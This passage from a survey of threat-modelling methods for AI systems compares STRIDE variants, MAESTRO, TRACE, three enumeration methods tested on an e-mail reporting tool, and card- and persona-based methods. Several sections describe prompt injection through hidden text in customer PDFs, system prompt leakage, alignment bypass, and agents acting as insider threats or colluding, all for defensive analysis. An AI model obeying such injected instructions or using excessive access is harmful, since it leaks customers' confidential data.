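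Mauri and Damiani also considered an attacker with remote access to the trained model who makes it run on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor. Predictions would then take twice as long and arrive out of date. They classified this as tampering, although the harm is a delay, which many analysts would call denial of service.

They then ranked the threats with DREAD, a scheme that averages scores from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Spoofing the data stream scored 4.0, tampering with it 4.4, and tampering with the model 5.2, all of which they rated medium risk. They acknowledge that DREAD can give inconsistent results because the scores are subjective, and used it only as a quick first assessment.

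In this case, the method's inventors applied it to a realistic design and identified a specific weakness. But they did not analyse the same system with ordinary STRIDE, ask anyone else to use their method, or draw up a reference list of threats. Precision, recall and agreement are therefore unknown. Their account also takes each asset's properties from the ready-made tables, so it offers little evidence about how well a team would do the failure analysis itself.

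### A second framework called STRIDE-AI

A framework from 2026 has the same name but a different approach. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, do not cite Mauri and Damiani's work. They give each STRIDE category a new meaning for AI systems:

| STRIDE category | New meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A service offers free access to a well-known model and records users' confidential code. |
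| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | Someone plants a hidden trigger in the training data. |
| Repudiation | Loss of provenance | Someone disables the logs, and nobody can trace a harmful output to its cause. |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Repeated queries reconstruct a patient's data from a medical model. |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Inputs that are costly to process slow the model down. |
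| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A prompt makes the model produce content that its safety training forbids. |

The new meanings would help an analyst who knows little about machine learning, but they are much narrower than the originals. In the e-mail reporting system, a rival who writes from an address resembling a customer's is spoofing but not impersonating a model, and someone who alters a PDF on its way to the company is tampering but not poisoning training data. A team using this table would also need the ordinary categories to find these threats.

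The analyst draws the data flows, marks "probabilistic trust boundaries" on them, and applies the table at each boundary. The analyst then draws attack trees and chooses mitigations by risk, which is likelihood times impact, each scored from 1 to 5.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried this on a chatbot similar to the e-mail tool. The chatbot, which ran on the small language model Llama-3-8b, answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' e-mails. They identified hidden instructions in those e-mails as a likely threat, then tested the chatbot with 50 malicious prompts, three times each. The prompts covered five kinds of attack, including instructions split across a harmless-looking message.

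The attacks succeeded in 80% of runs. The researchers then removed markup from retrieved documents and enclosed each e-mail in tags that identified it as a user's text. The success rate fell to 15%, and they lowered the risk score from 20 (critical) to 10 (medium). They presumably rounded the rates of 85% and 75% that they report for two kinds of attack, because 30 runs of each kind cannot produce exactly those rates.

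Their result mainly concerns the defences. They do not describe testing the new tags with a second set of prompts written to get around them, as a real attacker would try to do. They conclude that the framework correctly predicted indirect prompt injection as a critical risk, but they had chosen a chatbot that reads untrusted e-mails and already knew the research on such attacks. A better test would compare how analysts assess the design with and without the framework. The researchers name the single sandbox case as a main limitation, and they plan to study whether different assessors arrive at the same risk scores.

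### Where prompt injection belongs

Suppose a customer of the reporting company uses a hidden sentence in a PDF to instruct the model to include a competitor's figures in the next report. Analysts could reasonably classify this as tampering, spoofing or elevation of privilege.

The attack resembles tampering because the attacker changes the model's behaviour by changing its input. The company combines its own instructions with the customer's text, and the resulting prompt no longer matches what the company intended. Shostack's view of the X-ray attack also supports classifying this one as tampering. But the customer was entitled to write the PDF, and nobody altered it afterwards. A digital signature, a common defence against tampering, would only confirm that the file arrived as the attacker wrote it. The company would instead have to examine the content, for example to remove invisible text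 or reject files that seem to contain instructions.

The attack can be classed as spoofing because the customer's sentence passes for an order from the company. In an example from Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, a malicious e-mail contains a passage marked as if it came from the system. An analyst who sees the attack this way will look for a way to authenticate instructions. For example, the software could record where each piece of text came from and allow only the company's text to trigger actions. Putting tags around an e-mail is a weak form of this, because the model can still follow instructions inside them. Spoofing fits indirect injection better than direct injection, because a customer who logs in under his own name and tells a chatbot to ignore its rules is not pretending to be anyone else.

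Elevation of privilege describes what the attacker gains. The hidden sentence lets the customer use the report-writing process's permission to read a competitor's record, which the customer is not allowed to read directly. The obvious mitigation is to let the process fetch only the record of the customer it is writing for, so that the attack fails even when the model follows the hidden sentence. An employee could also approve any action that is hard to reverse. These limits do not help when the attacker needs no extra access, for example when the hidden sentence makes a report praise a particular supplier.

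Including "alignment bypass" makes this category broader and less useful for choosing a mitigation. Restricting a chatbot's access can keep it from reading out another customer's record, but not from breaking its rules by writing something offensive, which it can do without gaining access to any data or function.

A team can record an injection under both its entry point and its effect, as the e-mail tool example did with hidden text in PDF processing. If a form allows only one category, elevation of privilege is the safer choice wherever the model can reach sensitive data or other software, because it leads to controls that still work when a filter fails. Such controls matter because 15% of attacks got past the chatbot's new defences. If the model only writes text for a person to check, tampering describes the problem better.

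This argument assumes that analysts choose mitigations to fit the category, but they may not. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz classified indirect injection as elevation of privilege, yet their mitigations, cleaning the input and labelling its source, defend against tampering and spoofing. They did not report reducing what the chatbot could access.

### Components with several roles

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, often by calling other software. The security consultancy Bishop Fox argues in *Taking Maestro in Stride* that agents are hard to analyse with STRIDE because one component can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. The same component may also be a trusted insider for one system and a potentially hostile outsider for another.

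Bishop Fox illustrates this with an agent that books business flights. In the simplest version, the agent only looks up approved suppliers and employees' travel profiles. STRIDE is enough in that case, because replacing the agent with an ordinary program would hardly change the threats. The difficulty comes when the agent can also buy tickets from outside suppliers and take part in the company's approval process, because it then makes requests of its own and other systems have to decide whether to trust them.

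STRIDE-per-element can accommodate such an agent if the analyst draws its roles separately. As a process, the agent already has all six categories. Drawing its memory as a data store adds three element-category pairs, and treating the agent as an external entity to the software it calls adds two more, making 11 before counting the flows between the parts. The extra pairs repeat categories that the process already had, but they lead to different questions. Tampering with the process might mean changing its code, while tampering with the agent's memory might mean planting a false note that one supplier is the company's favourite.

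The agent's role as an actor is the easiest to overlook. If the e-mail tool's report writer could query the customer store and send messages on its own, the analyst would need to ask whether the store can distinguish the agent's requests from an employee's (spoofing) and whether the logs would later show which of them made a request (repudiation). STRIDE's chart lists the same two categories for a customer.

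### ASTRIDE's seventh category

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps STRIDE's six categories and adds a seventh, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. These include prompt injection, poisoning of an agent's context or memory, unsafe tool use, and "reasoning subversion". With A on the list, analysts have a direct reminder of attacks not named in the original six categories.

Unlike the others, the new category groups attacks by the kind of system they target, so it has no matching security property to suggest a control. It also overlaps with the older categories. For example, if an attacker tricks an agent into deleting a file, the agent has both used a tool unsafely and tampered with data.

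ASTRIDE is also a tool that automates the analysis. Several image-reading models examine a diagram and list the threats they find. OpenAI's gpt-oss, a language model, then combines the lists into one threat model. Bandara and colleagues trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 synthetic diagrams with threats already marked, setting aside a sixth of them for testing.

The ASTRIDE paper claims a significant improvement in the accuracy of threat identification, but it reports no precision or recall, even for the test diagrams. It shows that the models' errors fell during training and acknowledges signs of overfitting, which means that a model learns its examples too closely to do well on new ones. It also compares what two models found before and after training. One initially reported only prompt injection and later added context poisoning and unsafe use of tools. The model had learned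 to report these threats, so the longer list does not establish that they were real threats to the system or that nothing was missing.

### MAESTRO's layers

Ken Huang departs further from STRIDE in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025), published by the Cloud Security Alliance. He calls STRIDE a good starting point but argues that it is too narrow to address adversarial machine learning and data poisoning, and that it does not explicitly consider how agents affect one another. His alternative, MAESTRO, divides a system into seven layers and lists threats for each. The examples below are Huang's, except the layer 1 example, which comes from Bishop Fox.

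| Layer | What it contains | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The underlying AI models | Someone steals the model. |
| 2. Data operations | Databases and other stores the agent uses | Someone poisons the training data. |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Software for building agents | A library contains malicious code. |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The machines or cloud services that run the agent | An intruder uses the machines to mine cryptocurrency. |
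| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | Logs reveal sensitive information. |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across the other layers | An attacker evades an AI security agent. |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The agents' dealings with users, businesses and other agents | A malicious agent poses as a legitimate one. |

Huang's criticism is partly too strong. Data poisoning alters data without permission, so it fits tampering, and Mauri and Damiani place several forms of it there. STRIDE does lack guidance that would prompt an analyst to consider data poisoning. Many of MAESTRO's threats are STRIDE threats applied to a particular layer. For example, Huang lists denial of service separately in layers 2, 3, 4 and 5.

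Other threats on his list would be harder to identify using STRIDE's categories. They include agents that secretly coordinate to manipulate a market, and inaccurate descriptions of what an agent can do, which lead people to rely on it too much. In Bishop Fox's example, which involves no attacker, the flight agent books the right days in the wrong year because tickets for later dates cost less.

A team can use layers and STRIDE categories together, using the layers to decide where to look and the categories to identify what could go wrong there. Bishop Fox recommends STRIDE for an overall view of the environment and MAESTRO for a closer look at the AI components. Other frameworks, such as ADMIn, also sort threats by target, in its case separating attacks on datasets, models and inputs.

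Choosing a layer can be as difficult as choosing a STRIDE letter. Bishop Fox places an agent with excessive permissions in layer 6 in one example and in layer 4 in another, and says the same problem is also tampering. It assigns layer 7 to a supplier's response that tells the agent to skip an approval step. By contrast, *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an analysis of a payment protocol for agents, assigns an attack through poisoned context to layer 1 because the attack exploits the model's behaviour. To limit such disagreements, it includes explicit rules that a threat belongs in layer 1 only if it depends on how the model behaves, and that a change to a tool's metadata belongs in the layer of the object the change affects.

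Researchers have applied MAESTRO to several kinds of agent. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, built a prototype that monitors networks and used MAESTRO's layers to look for vulnerabilities in it. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) matches the parts of a web-browsing agent to the layers. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) applies them to systems in which agents communicate through Google's A2A protocol. These papers show that the layers can organise an analysis of quite different systems, but they don't show that analysts overlook fewer threats by using them.

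Adoption of MAESTRO may also be limited. In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) describe security teams that already run agents in production but have not yet put threat models into practice. They do not attribute this to a lack of knowledge, since MAESTRO had already given teams a conceptual map. The framework is also still changing. *MAESTRO v2*, which the Cloud Security Alliance released for open peer review in June 2026, has ten layers in three domains, so teams that adopt it will have to reclassify their existing threats.

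### Who acts, and with what authority

Beyer objects that STRIDE's categories contain no information about who acts or whether that person or program had permission, a problem that is especially serious for agents. Beyer distinguishes authorisation, a check on one action, from authority, everything that someone in a given role can cause. A sentence hidden in a PDF could make a report-writing agent read a record, write a report and send it to a customer. The agent may pass the check on each action, in which case the competitor's figures leave the company even though every check worked as designed.

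In July 2026, AI agents under test were the unauthorised actors in a real breach. An analyst who lists only customers, employees and outside attackers as actors would leave out the company's own agents. The Cloud Security Alliance describes compromised agents as insider threats that hold legitimate credentials. According to Bishop Fox, some organisations now treat their own agents as insider threats from the start of an analysis.

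In STRIDE's defence, its categories still describe the effects. Leaking the competitor's figures is information disclosure whether the cause is a dishonest employee, an outsider or an agent following a hidden instruction. Beyer accepts this much, since his method, TRACE, keeps STRIDE as the step for finding threats. Before that step, analysts identify the actors, the roles with special authority, the assets, the points where data or control passes between domains, and the "critical invariants", or conditions that must always hold. For example, the reporting company could adopt the invariant that no report contains another customer's data. Analysts can then ask what might break it, including actions that the system permits.

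*Beyond the Mandate* has a more compact solution. For each threat, it records the actor, the surface the actor works on, and the actor's capability and goal. A team could add the STRIDE category as a fifth entry. For the hidden sentence, the record would name a registered customer as the actor, the PDF attachment as the surface, the ability to send files as the capability, a competitor's figures as the goal, and information disclosure as the STRIDE category. It would also help to record that the agent had permission to read those figures, because that permission is the part the company can change.

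The reply is less convincing when several actors work together. If two agents each have to approve a payment and both read the same malicious document, neither approval looks wrong on its own. An analyst who reviews the agents one at a time may count the second approval as a safeguard against the first. Beyer adds a step for combinations of actors, in which the team checks whether supposedly independent parties are independent. He concedes that TRACE takes more work than a quick pass with STRIDE and that he has not tested it in a controlled study. He proposes comparing it with STRIDE alone to see which finds more threats from collusion and from actors who stay within their permissions.

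## Three AI-specific enumeration methods on one company's system

Most researchers who adapted STRIDE to AI tried their own framework on a system they chose, which makes the results hard to compare. In a July 2026 study, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three methods developed by others to the same e-mail reporting tool and asked seven of the company's developers what they thought of the results.

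### How the researchers chose the methods

They began with a rapid literature review, which is quicker and narrower than a full systematic one. In June 2025, they searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 337 papers. They cut these to 137 by screening titles and abstracts, then to 8 by reading the full texts. To be included, a paper had to describe a technique that starts from a system's architecture, consider threats relevant to generative AI, be in English, and come from an established software engineering or security venue.

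Because of the architecture requirement, the study did not test any card or persona method. The venue requirement would also have excluded guidance from industry bodies, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO.

The eight papers describe six methods, because Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI and a tool called ThreatFinderAI each have two papers. The researchers wanted those designed for generative AI that had already been through a case study. Only two qualified, so they dropped the case-study condition to admit a third.

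The exception was probably the AI-as-a-Service framework, although the study's text names ADMIn. The study's table of the eight papers lists a case study for ADMIn but only a proof of concept for the AI-as-a-Service framework, and ADMIn's inventors report applying their method to two real products. The AI-as-a-Service framework went on to cover the fewest categories of threat.

### The AI-as-a-Service framework and ADMIn

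Gülen and colleagues at Ericsson wrote *Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework* (2024) for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, in which operators could offer customers AI as a service. The analyst draws a data flow diagram and considers four groups of assets: data, models, environment and processes. For each group, the framework lists threats by STRIDE category, with possible mitigations. The threats include model poisoning, model inversion, model extraction, evasion and membership inference.

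*ADMIn* (Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, 2024), short for "attacks on dataset, model and input", collects attacks from research on adversarial AI and arranges them in a taxonomy. It also maps them onto its own diagram of how teams develop AI-based software, so a team can see which attacks to consider at each stage. The method includes guidance on ranking threats and choosing mitigations. Unlike the Ericsson framework, it names prompt injection.

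### ThreatFinderAI

ThreatFinderAI is a web-based tool that automates part of the search. Its inventors, von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, divide the work into seven steps:

1. The user names a key asset and the property to protect, such as customer data and confidentiality.
2. The user draws the system with a library of 72 symbols for AI assets. The drawing should include work that a supplier does, such as collecting the data for a pre-trained model.
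3. The tool extracts the assets from the drawing.
4. The tool looks up threats to those assets in catalogues from ENISA (the European Union's cybersecurity agency), OWASP and the research organisation MITRE.
5. The user reviews the suggested threats and keeps those that apply.
6. The tool suggests controls for them.
7. If the company wants a financial estimate, experts guess how often each harm might occur and what it would cost, and the tool simulates the total loss.

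The inventors call the linked catalogues an "attack graph", a term that often refers to a map of the steps an attacker could take towards a goal. Here, the graph connects each threat to a type of asset and a stage in a model's life, so the tool can look threats up automatically.

They tested the tool on a planned healthcare platform for sharing and analysing clinical data. Three security experts and a data scientist first identified 44 threats by hand. Seven people with no cybersecurity knowledge then watched a video tutorial and modelled the same platform with the tool. The experts judged that four of the seven, including a pharmacist who knew little about AI, found every relevant threat. The paper's summary says that participants identified "all potential threats", which overstates this result.

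The participants also had an easier task than the experts. The tool's catalogue contained 96 threats, including all 44 on the experts' list, so the participants only had to recognise the relevant ones. Someone who accepted all 96 would have had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.46. Von der Assen and colleagues do not report precision, but they acknowledge that users still have to discard less relevant threats.

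In a second test, a law firm considered using a language model to draft objection letters from customer records and case files. The firm chose customer data as its key asset and confidentiality as its goal. The tool extracted ten assets from the drawing and displayed the four that mattered for confidentiality: customer information, case files, and the model's input and output.

The analysis then focused on customer information. The tool suggested six threats, and the architect removed three that arise during model development. The remaining threats were that sensitive data could leak through the prompt, appear in the model's output, or be stolen from the customer database.

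Prompt injection was not among the three, although the model would read case files from an outside service. The architect had set those files aside because they were not critical to the firm. An analyst who starts from what needs protection may dismiss a file that has little value but could carry an attack.

The firm's loss estimates should also be read with caution. For lost customers, the experts estimated 0 to 5 incidents in ten years, at 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each. Multiplying the midpoints of those ranges gives 750,000 francs, but the simulation produced a median of about 1.8 million.

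### Results on the e-mail tool

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied the methods themselves. They limited the analysis to the four processes they thought involved language models, with five incoming and six outgoing data flows. They then matched the threats to the 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications.

In the list, "improper output handling" means other software uses a model's output without checking it. "Excessive agency" means a model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. "Vector and embedding weaknesses" affect the indexes that some systems use to find relevant text. The researchers marked this category as not applicable to the e-mail tool. "Unbounded consumption" is uncontrolled use of a model, which can run up costs or make the service unavailable.

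| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | – | 4 processes | 4 processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4 processes | 3 outgoing flows | 4 processes, 3 outgoing flows |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | – | – | – |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 5 incoming flows, 3 outgoing flows |
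| Improper output handling | – | – | – |
| Excessive agency | – | – | – |
| System prompt leakage | – | – | – |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | – | – | – |
| Unbounded consumption | 2 processes | 2 processes | 2 processes |
| **Categories covered, out of 9** | **3** | **4** | **4** |

The study concludes that ThreatFinderAI gave the broadest support, but ADMIn covered the same four categories. ThreatFinderAI led only in the number of places where the researchers recorded a threat, with 21 compared with 18 for ADMIn and 15 for the AI-as-a-Service framework.

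That lead depends partly on how they recorded the threats. ThreatFinderAI has its own symbols, so they had to redraw the system and then translate the results back to the original diagram. When translating, they listed each data-ingestion threat once for every incoming flow, which turned one threat into five entries. A company that used all three methods would still cover only four categories, so it would gain little over using ADMIn or ThreatFinderAI alone.

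The information disclosure entries also omit the flow of pre-processed customer records, though they include the flow of attachment metadata, which is probably less sensitive. The researchers explain that they left out status messages because these reveal little, but they give no reason for leaving out the records.

### Did the STRIDE-based method miss prompt injection?

The table shows no prompt injection for the AI-as-a-Service framework, partly because the framework labels threats differently. Its list includes evasion, which Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe as manipulating outside inputs to alter a model's behaviour or bypass the intended processing. A prompt injection, such as a sentence hidden in a customer's PDF, can do both. The researchers did not match evasion to prompt injection, presumably because they found the correspondence unclear.

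They interpreted the framework more broadly for data poisoning, which it does not list. They recorded it on all five incoming flows because an analyst could treat it as tampering. An analyst could also treat prompt injection as tampering, in which case the framework would cover four categories, like the other two.

The missing name could still matter in practice. A developer who has never heard of prompt injection may take "evasion" to mean disguising a spam message and never consider that a PDF could contain instructions that the model follows. One of the surveyed developers called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", which suggests that at least some of the team needed a method that named it.

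### Five categories that no method covered

Invented examples from the e-mail tool show what the missing categories might involve:

- **Supply chain:** A library that the company uses to read PDFs contains malicious code.
- **Improper output handling:** The model writes a script into a report, and the customer's dashboard runs it.
- **Excessive agency:** The report generation step can read every customer's records when it needs only one customer's.
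- **System prompt leakage:** A customer gets the tool to print its hidden instructions in a report.
- **Misinformation:** A customer orders stock on the strength of a sales figure that the model made up.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues attribute the supply-chain gap to the methods' catalogues and diagrams, which had no explicit place for items such as third-party machine-learning libraries. The study's scope may also have contributed, since a malicious library does not appear as a data flow and the dashboards were outside the part of the system analysed. ThreatFinderAI's developers tell users to include the supplier's work in the diagram as well as their own, so a wider diagram might have led the tool to suggest more threats.

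The scope does not explain the failure to find excessive agency, because the report generation step was one of the four processes in scope and its permissions are a basic fact about it. An analyst working from a list of attacks can check whether someone could poison the step's data or overload it without asking whether the step needs all the access it has. Such a list also doesn't help the analyst find misinformation, which can occur without an attacker.

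The table shows whether a method produced any threat in a category, but not how many real threats the analysts overlooked. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues had no reference list of threats to this system, and they do not report false positives. For example, all three methods have an entry for poisoning the authorisation data used in report generation, but the company would need to know who could alter that data before deciding whether the threat was realistic.

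The study measured the three methods against the OWASP list, which may have favoured ThreatFinderAI because one of its catalogues comes from OWASP. A team could also check each part of the diagram directly against that list, and would then consider all nine applicable categories. The study did not test this easier approach, so it is not known whether the three methods would find more real threats. It did not test ordinary STRIDE either, so its claim that traditional methods are insufficient for generative AI does not rest on a comparison.

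### What the developers thought

The seven developers read a report that described the three methods, the threats found with each, and their coverage of the OWASP categories. They then rated each method on seven criteria, using a six-point scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". The criteria included whether the method identified important threats, whether it revealed threats the developers would otherwise have missed, and how much effort regular use would take.

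ThreatFinderAI had the highest average on all seven points. It did particularly well on effort and on finding threats specific to generative AI, and the researchers suggest its automation and outside catalogues may be the reason.

The AI-as-a-Service framework scored higher than ADMIn for identifying important threats, revealing overlooked ones, suggesting clear mitigations, and fitting into the team's existing work. This is surprising because the developers consistently named prompt injection among the most valuable threats, and according to the table, only ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI identified it. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that the framework's more detailed descriptions may have helped. They also point out that the attacks on models that ADMIn covers had limited relevance to a company that rents its models.

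These ratings are weak evidence about how the methods would work in practice. The developers had not used any of them, so their scores for effort are guesses. In a test by ThreatFinderAI's inventors, people who used the tool gave it an average of 62 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, with individual scores from 45 to 85. The developers had also seen the coverage results before rating the methods, which may have influenced how well they thought each one found AI-specific threats. With only seven respondents from one team, small differences in the averages mean little.

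All three methods received their lowest scores for finding socio-technical threats, which arise from how people and technology interact. The researchers connect this with the fact that no method covered excessive agency, but that category mainly concerns what a model has permission to do. Misinformation is a closer match, because the harm often depends on someone believing the model. No method covered misinformation either, so the low scores are still consistent with the coverage table.

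To close this gap, the researchers propose that threat models show where a model's mistakes could spread, who is responsible for checking its output, and where people might rely on it too much. In the e-mail tool, that could mean adding to the diagram the employee who approves reports, and asking what happens when 50 reports arrive in an afternoon. The study provides no evidence on whether cards or personas would prompt such questions more reliably.

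The developers said they would adopt a method if it came with templates or checklists, short training sessions, clear ownership, and a connection to the ticketing system they already use to track work.

### The 2026 edition of the OWASP list

In August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list. It kept the ten categories but changed the order of eight and broadened system prompt leakage into "hidden context exposure". According to SC Media, this category includes developer instructions, descriptions of the model's tools, and policy information not intended for users. The table below combines the two rankings with the study's results.

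| Category | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Methods that covered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | ADMIn, ThreatFinderAI |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | All three |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | None |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | None |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | All three |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | All three |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | None |
| Hidden context exposure | 7 | 8 | None |
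| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Not applicable |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | None |

The new order does not change how many categories each method covered. The methods look slightly better by rank alone, because unbounded consumption rose four places and improper output handling fell five. But the gaps look more serious given the new edition's evidence about which risks lead to recorded incidents.

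Earlier editions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 relied on practitioners' judgement. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases for the 2026 edition, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

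The practitioner vote and the incident data differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the data. Excessive agency ranked high in both. The three methods produced no threats in either category, though both are associated with real failures in OWASP's data.

Prompt injection, the only category on which the methods differed, would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. That is plausible, but the databases may also miss attacks on a single company's private tool. Either way, the reporting company should not ignore prompt injection because of the low count, since its tool reads PDFs from outsiders and its developers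 had only just learned of the threat.

OWASP advises designers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model can do and where its output can go. For the e-mail tool, this means checking what the report generation step has permission to do, which is also how the company would find excessive agency. A team using any of the three methods would need to add that check itself.

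## Security Cards and personae non gratae: how a session works

The developers who rated three enumeration methods for the e-mail tool gave all three their lowest scores for threats that arise between people and technology. Security Cards and the persona non grata method start with people rather than a diagram, so sales staff and lawyers can help look for such threats from the beginning.

### The deck

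Researchers from two University of Washington laboratories made the Security Cards. One laboratory studies security and privacy, and the other studies value sensitive design, which considers human values throughout the design of a technology. *The Security Cards* (Denning, Friedman and Kohno, 2013) calls the deck a brainstorming toolkit and suggests that students could use it to learn about threats, developers to design a product, and project teams to discuss threats with management.

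The 42 cards fall into four groups, which the makers call dimensions:

| Dimension | Cards | Question for the group | Some of the topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Impact | 9 | What could people lose if someone compromised the system? | Personal data, financial wellbeing, relationships, the biosphere |
| Adversary's Motivations | 13 | Who might attack the system, and why? | Money, revenge, curiosity, convenience, protection |
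| Adversary's Resources | 11 | What could the adversary draw on? | Expertise, time, inside knowledge, impunity |
| Adversary's Methods | 9 | How might the adversary attack? | Coercion, physical attack, cover-up, abuse of processes |

Each total includes a blank card, on which the group can write its own topic, and a card for anything "unusual". That leaves 34 cards with a specific topic.

The front of a card shows its title, its dimension and a photograph. The back has questions to start the discussion and, on most cards, a few examples. In the deck, *Security and Privacy Threat Discovery Cards* (2013), the back of the Processes card has a question about how an adversary might exploit "technical or bureaucratic processes". The examples include backups, password recovery and conning technical support.

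The Technological Attack card lists four of STRIDE's six categories among its examples: spoofing, repudiation, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Most of the other cards cover what STRIDE leaves to the analyst, such as what an attacker wants and how much time he has.

The makers included human impact to broaden the analysis. Denning's slides on teaching the subject, *Security (Threats)*, describe connected devices with sensors and actuators as "a new landscape of attack impacts". The Physical Wellbeing card lists medical devices and cars as possible targets. The e-mail tool cannot injure anyone directly, but its reports affect what customers buy and whom they trust.

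### Sorting the cards

On the deck's information sheet, Denning and colleagues suggest working in groups of three to five. The members read at least one card from each dimension in full. They rank the cards within each dimension by how relevant and how risky each topic is for their system, then discuss why they chose that order and whether any attack scenarios or types of attacker are emerging.

The University of Washington's lesson plan *The Security Cards – Sorting by Importance* (2013) adds an order and a timetable. The group starts with Human Impact and moves on to motivations, resources and methods, spending 7 to 10 minutes on each dimension, or about 28 to 40 minutes in total. It uses the motivations it ranks highest to sketch likely adversaries, then considers what resources they would have and what attacks they could carry out. Finally, the group reviews all the sorted cards, and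 some groups present their rankings to the class.

According to the lesson plan, there is no right order for the cards. One participant may call a card relevant because someone is likely to attempt the attack, another because the attack would probably succeed, and a third because success would do a lot of damage. At the reporting company, a salesperson might rank Money above Curiosity or Boredom because rivals have more to gain than bored employees. An engineer might reverse the two because employees can already open customer records, which the salesperson may not have known. The company can then ask whether all employees need that access.

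In *Adventures in Threat Modeling*, a Software Engineering Institute presentation, Mead (2018) advises groups at this stage to keep ideas that seem unlikely or illogical. This can produce a long list of uneven quality. Neither of the university's activities includes a form for recording threats, so someone has to write up the results before the engineers can act on them.

### One card from each dimension

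In this invented session, a salesperson, a lawyer and an engineer from the reporting company draw one card from each dimension instead of sorting the whole deck. Each person responds to every card.

| Card | Salesperson | Lawyer | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships (Human Impact) | Two customers compete for the same contracts. If one sees the other's figures in a report, we could lose both. | We promised every customer confidentiality, so a leak could end in court. | If the model service fails for a day, reports arrive late and customers blame us. |
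| Money (Adversary's Motivations) | A rival could register as a customer to learn what our clients are buying. | Someone could read a report early and trade in a customer's shares. | Someone could put unrelated tasks in e-mails and use our model for free. |
| Inside Knowledge (Adversary's Resources) | A former colleague now works for a rival and knows how we deal with customers. | Our contracts describe how we process attachments. | The contractor who wrote our prompts may still have a copy. |
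| Processes (Adversary's Methods) | When customers are in a hurry, we change their e-mail address over the phone. | Someone could pose as a customer and formally request a copy of its data. | When a PDF fails validation, staff sometimes push it through by hand. |

Several of these answers are weaknesses or facts about the company, and become threats only when the group combines them. For example, a rival who knows about the phone calls could pose as a customer and have that customer's reports sent to another address. An engineer using the data flow diagram could easily miss this threat, because a call to the sales office is not a data flow inside the tool.

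Nobody in the example mentions instructions hidden in a PDF. An engineer in a real session might, but the deck dates from 2013 and has no examples involving language models, so someone who had never heard of the attack would not learn about it from the deck. The closest card is Indirect Attack, which covers using an "unexpected or overlooked system property" to get around a system's defences. Its examples include timing attacks and measuring a machine's power use.

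### Inventing an adversary

The persona non grata method came from DePaul University in Chicago. Cleland-Huang (2014), in *How Well Do You Know Your Personae Non Gratae?*, observed that the need to protect health and financial data can seem so obvious that people analyse it only briefly and write generic security requirements. For the e-mail tool, such a requirement might be "Encrypt all customer data". This is sensible, but it would not stop a customer from finding a competitor's figures in a report that he is entitled to open.

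Product designers already used personas, which are detailed descriptions of imaginary users. In *Advanced Threat Modeling (ATM)*, a set of course slides, Mead (2017) gives the example of Thomas, a 76-year-old retired accountant who enjoys technology as long as it doesn't get in his way. Mead relates the persona non grata, the hostile version of a persona, to "negative personas", the people a product is not meant to serve. Negative personas range from early adopters to criminals.

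Designers normally base ordinary personas on interviews and surveys, but teams usually invent personae non gratae by brainstorming. These personas therefore reflect what the team already believes about attackers.

A persona non grata has four parts:

1. **Motivation:** what drives the person, such as money, revenge, recognition or amusement.
2. **Goals:** what the person wants to do, and how he or she plans to get away with it.
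3. **Skills:** what the person can do, and any other advantages, such as access to equipment or a friend with the right expertise.
4. **Misuse cases:** how the person would use the system to reach those goals.

### Mike

Both of Mead's presentations use the example of Mike, who worked for a contractor installing radio-controlled sewage equipment for a local authority. After leaving the contractor, he applied for a job with the authority, which turned him down. He is bitter and wants revenge on both. His goals are to make raw sewage leak into parks and rivers, pass the leaks off as malfunctions, and turn the public against the authority and the contractor.

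Mike knows the control computers, their software and the radio protocols, and he has access to specialised equipment. Mead lists four misuse cases:

1. He steals a control computer and radio equipment from his former employer.
2. He uses the computer to set up a fake pumping control station.
3. He gains remote access to the control system and disables the alarms at pumping stations.
4. He sends radio commands that make the stations release sewage.

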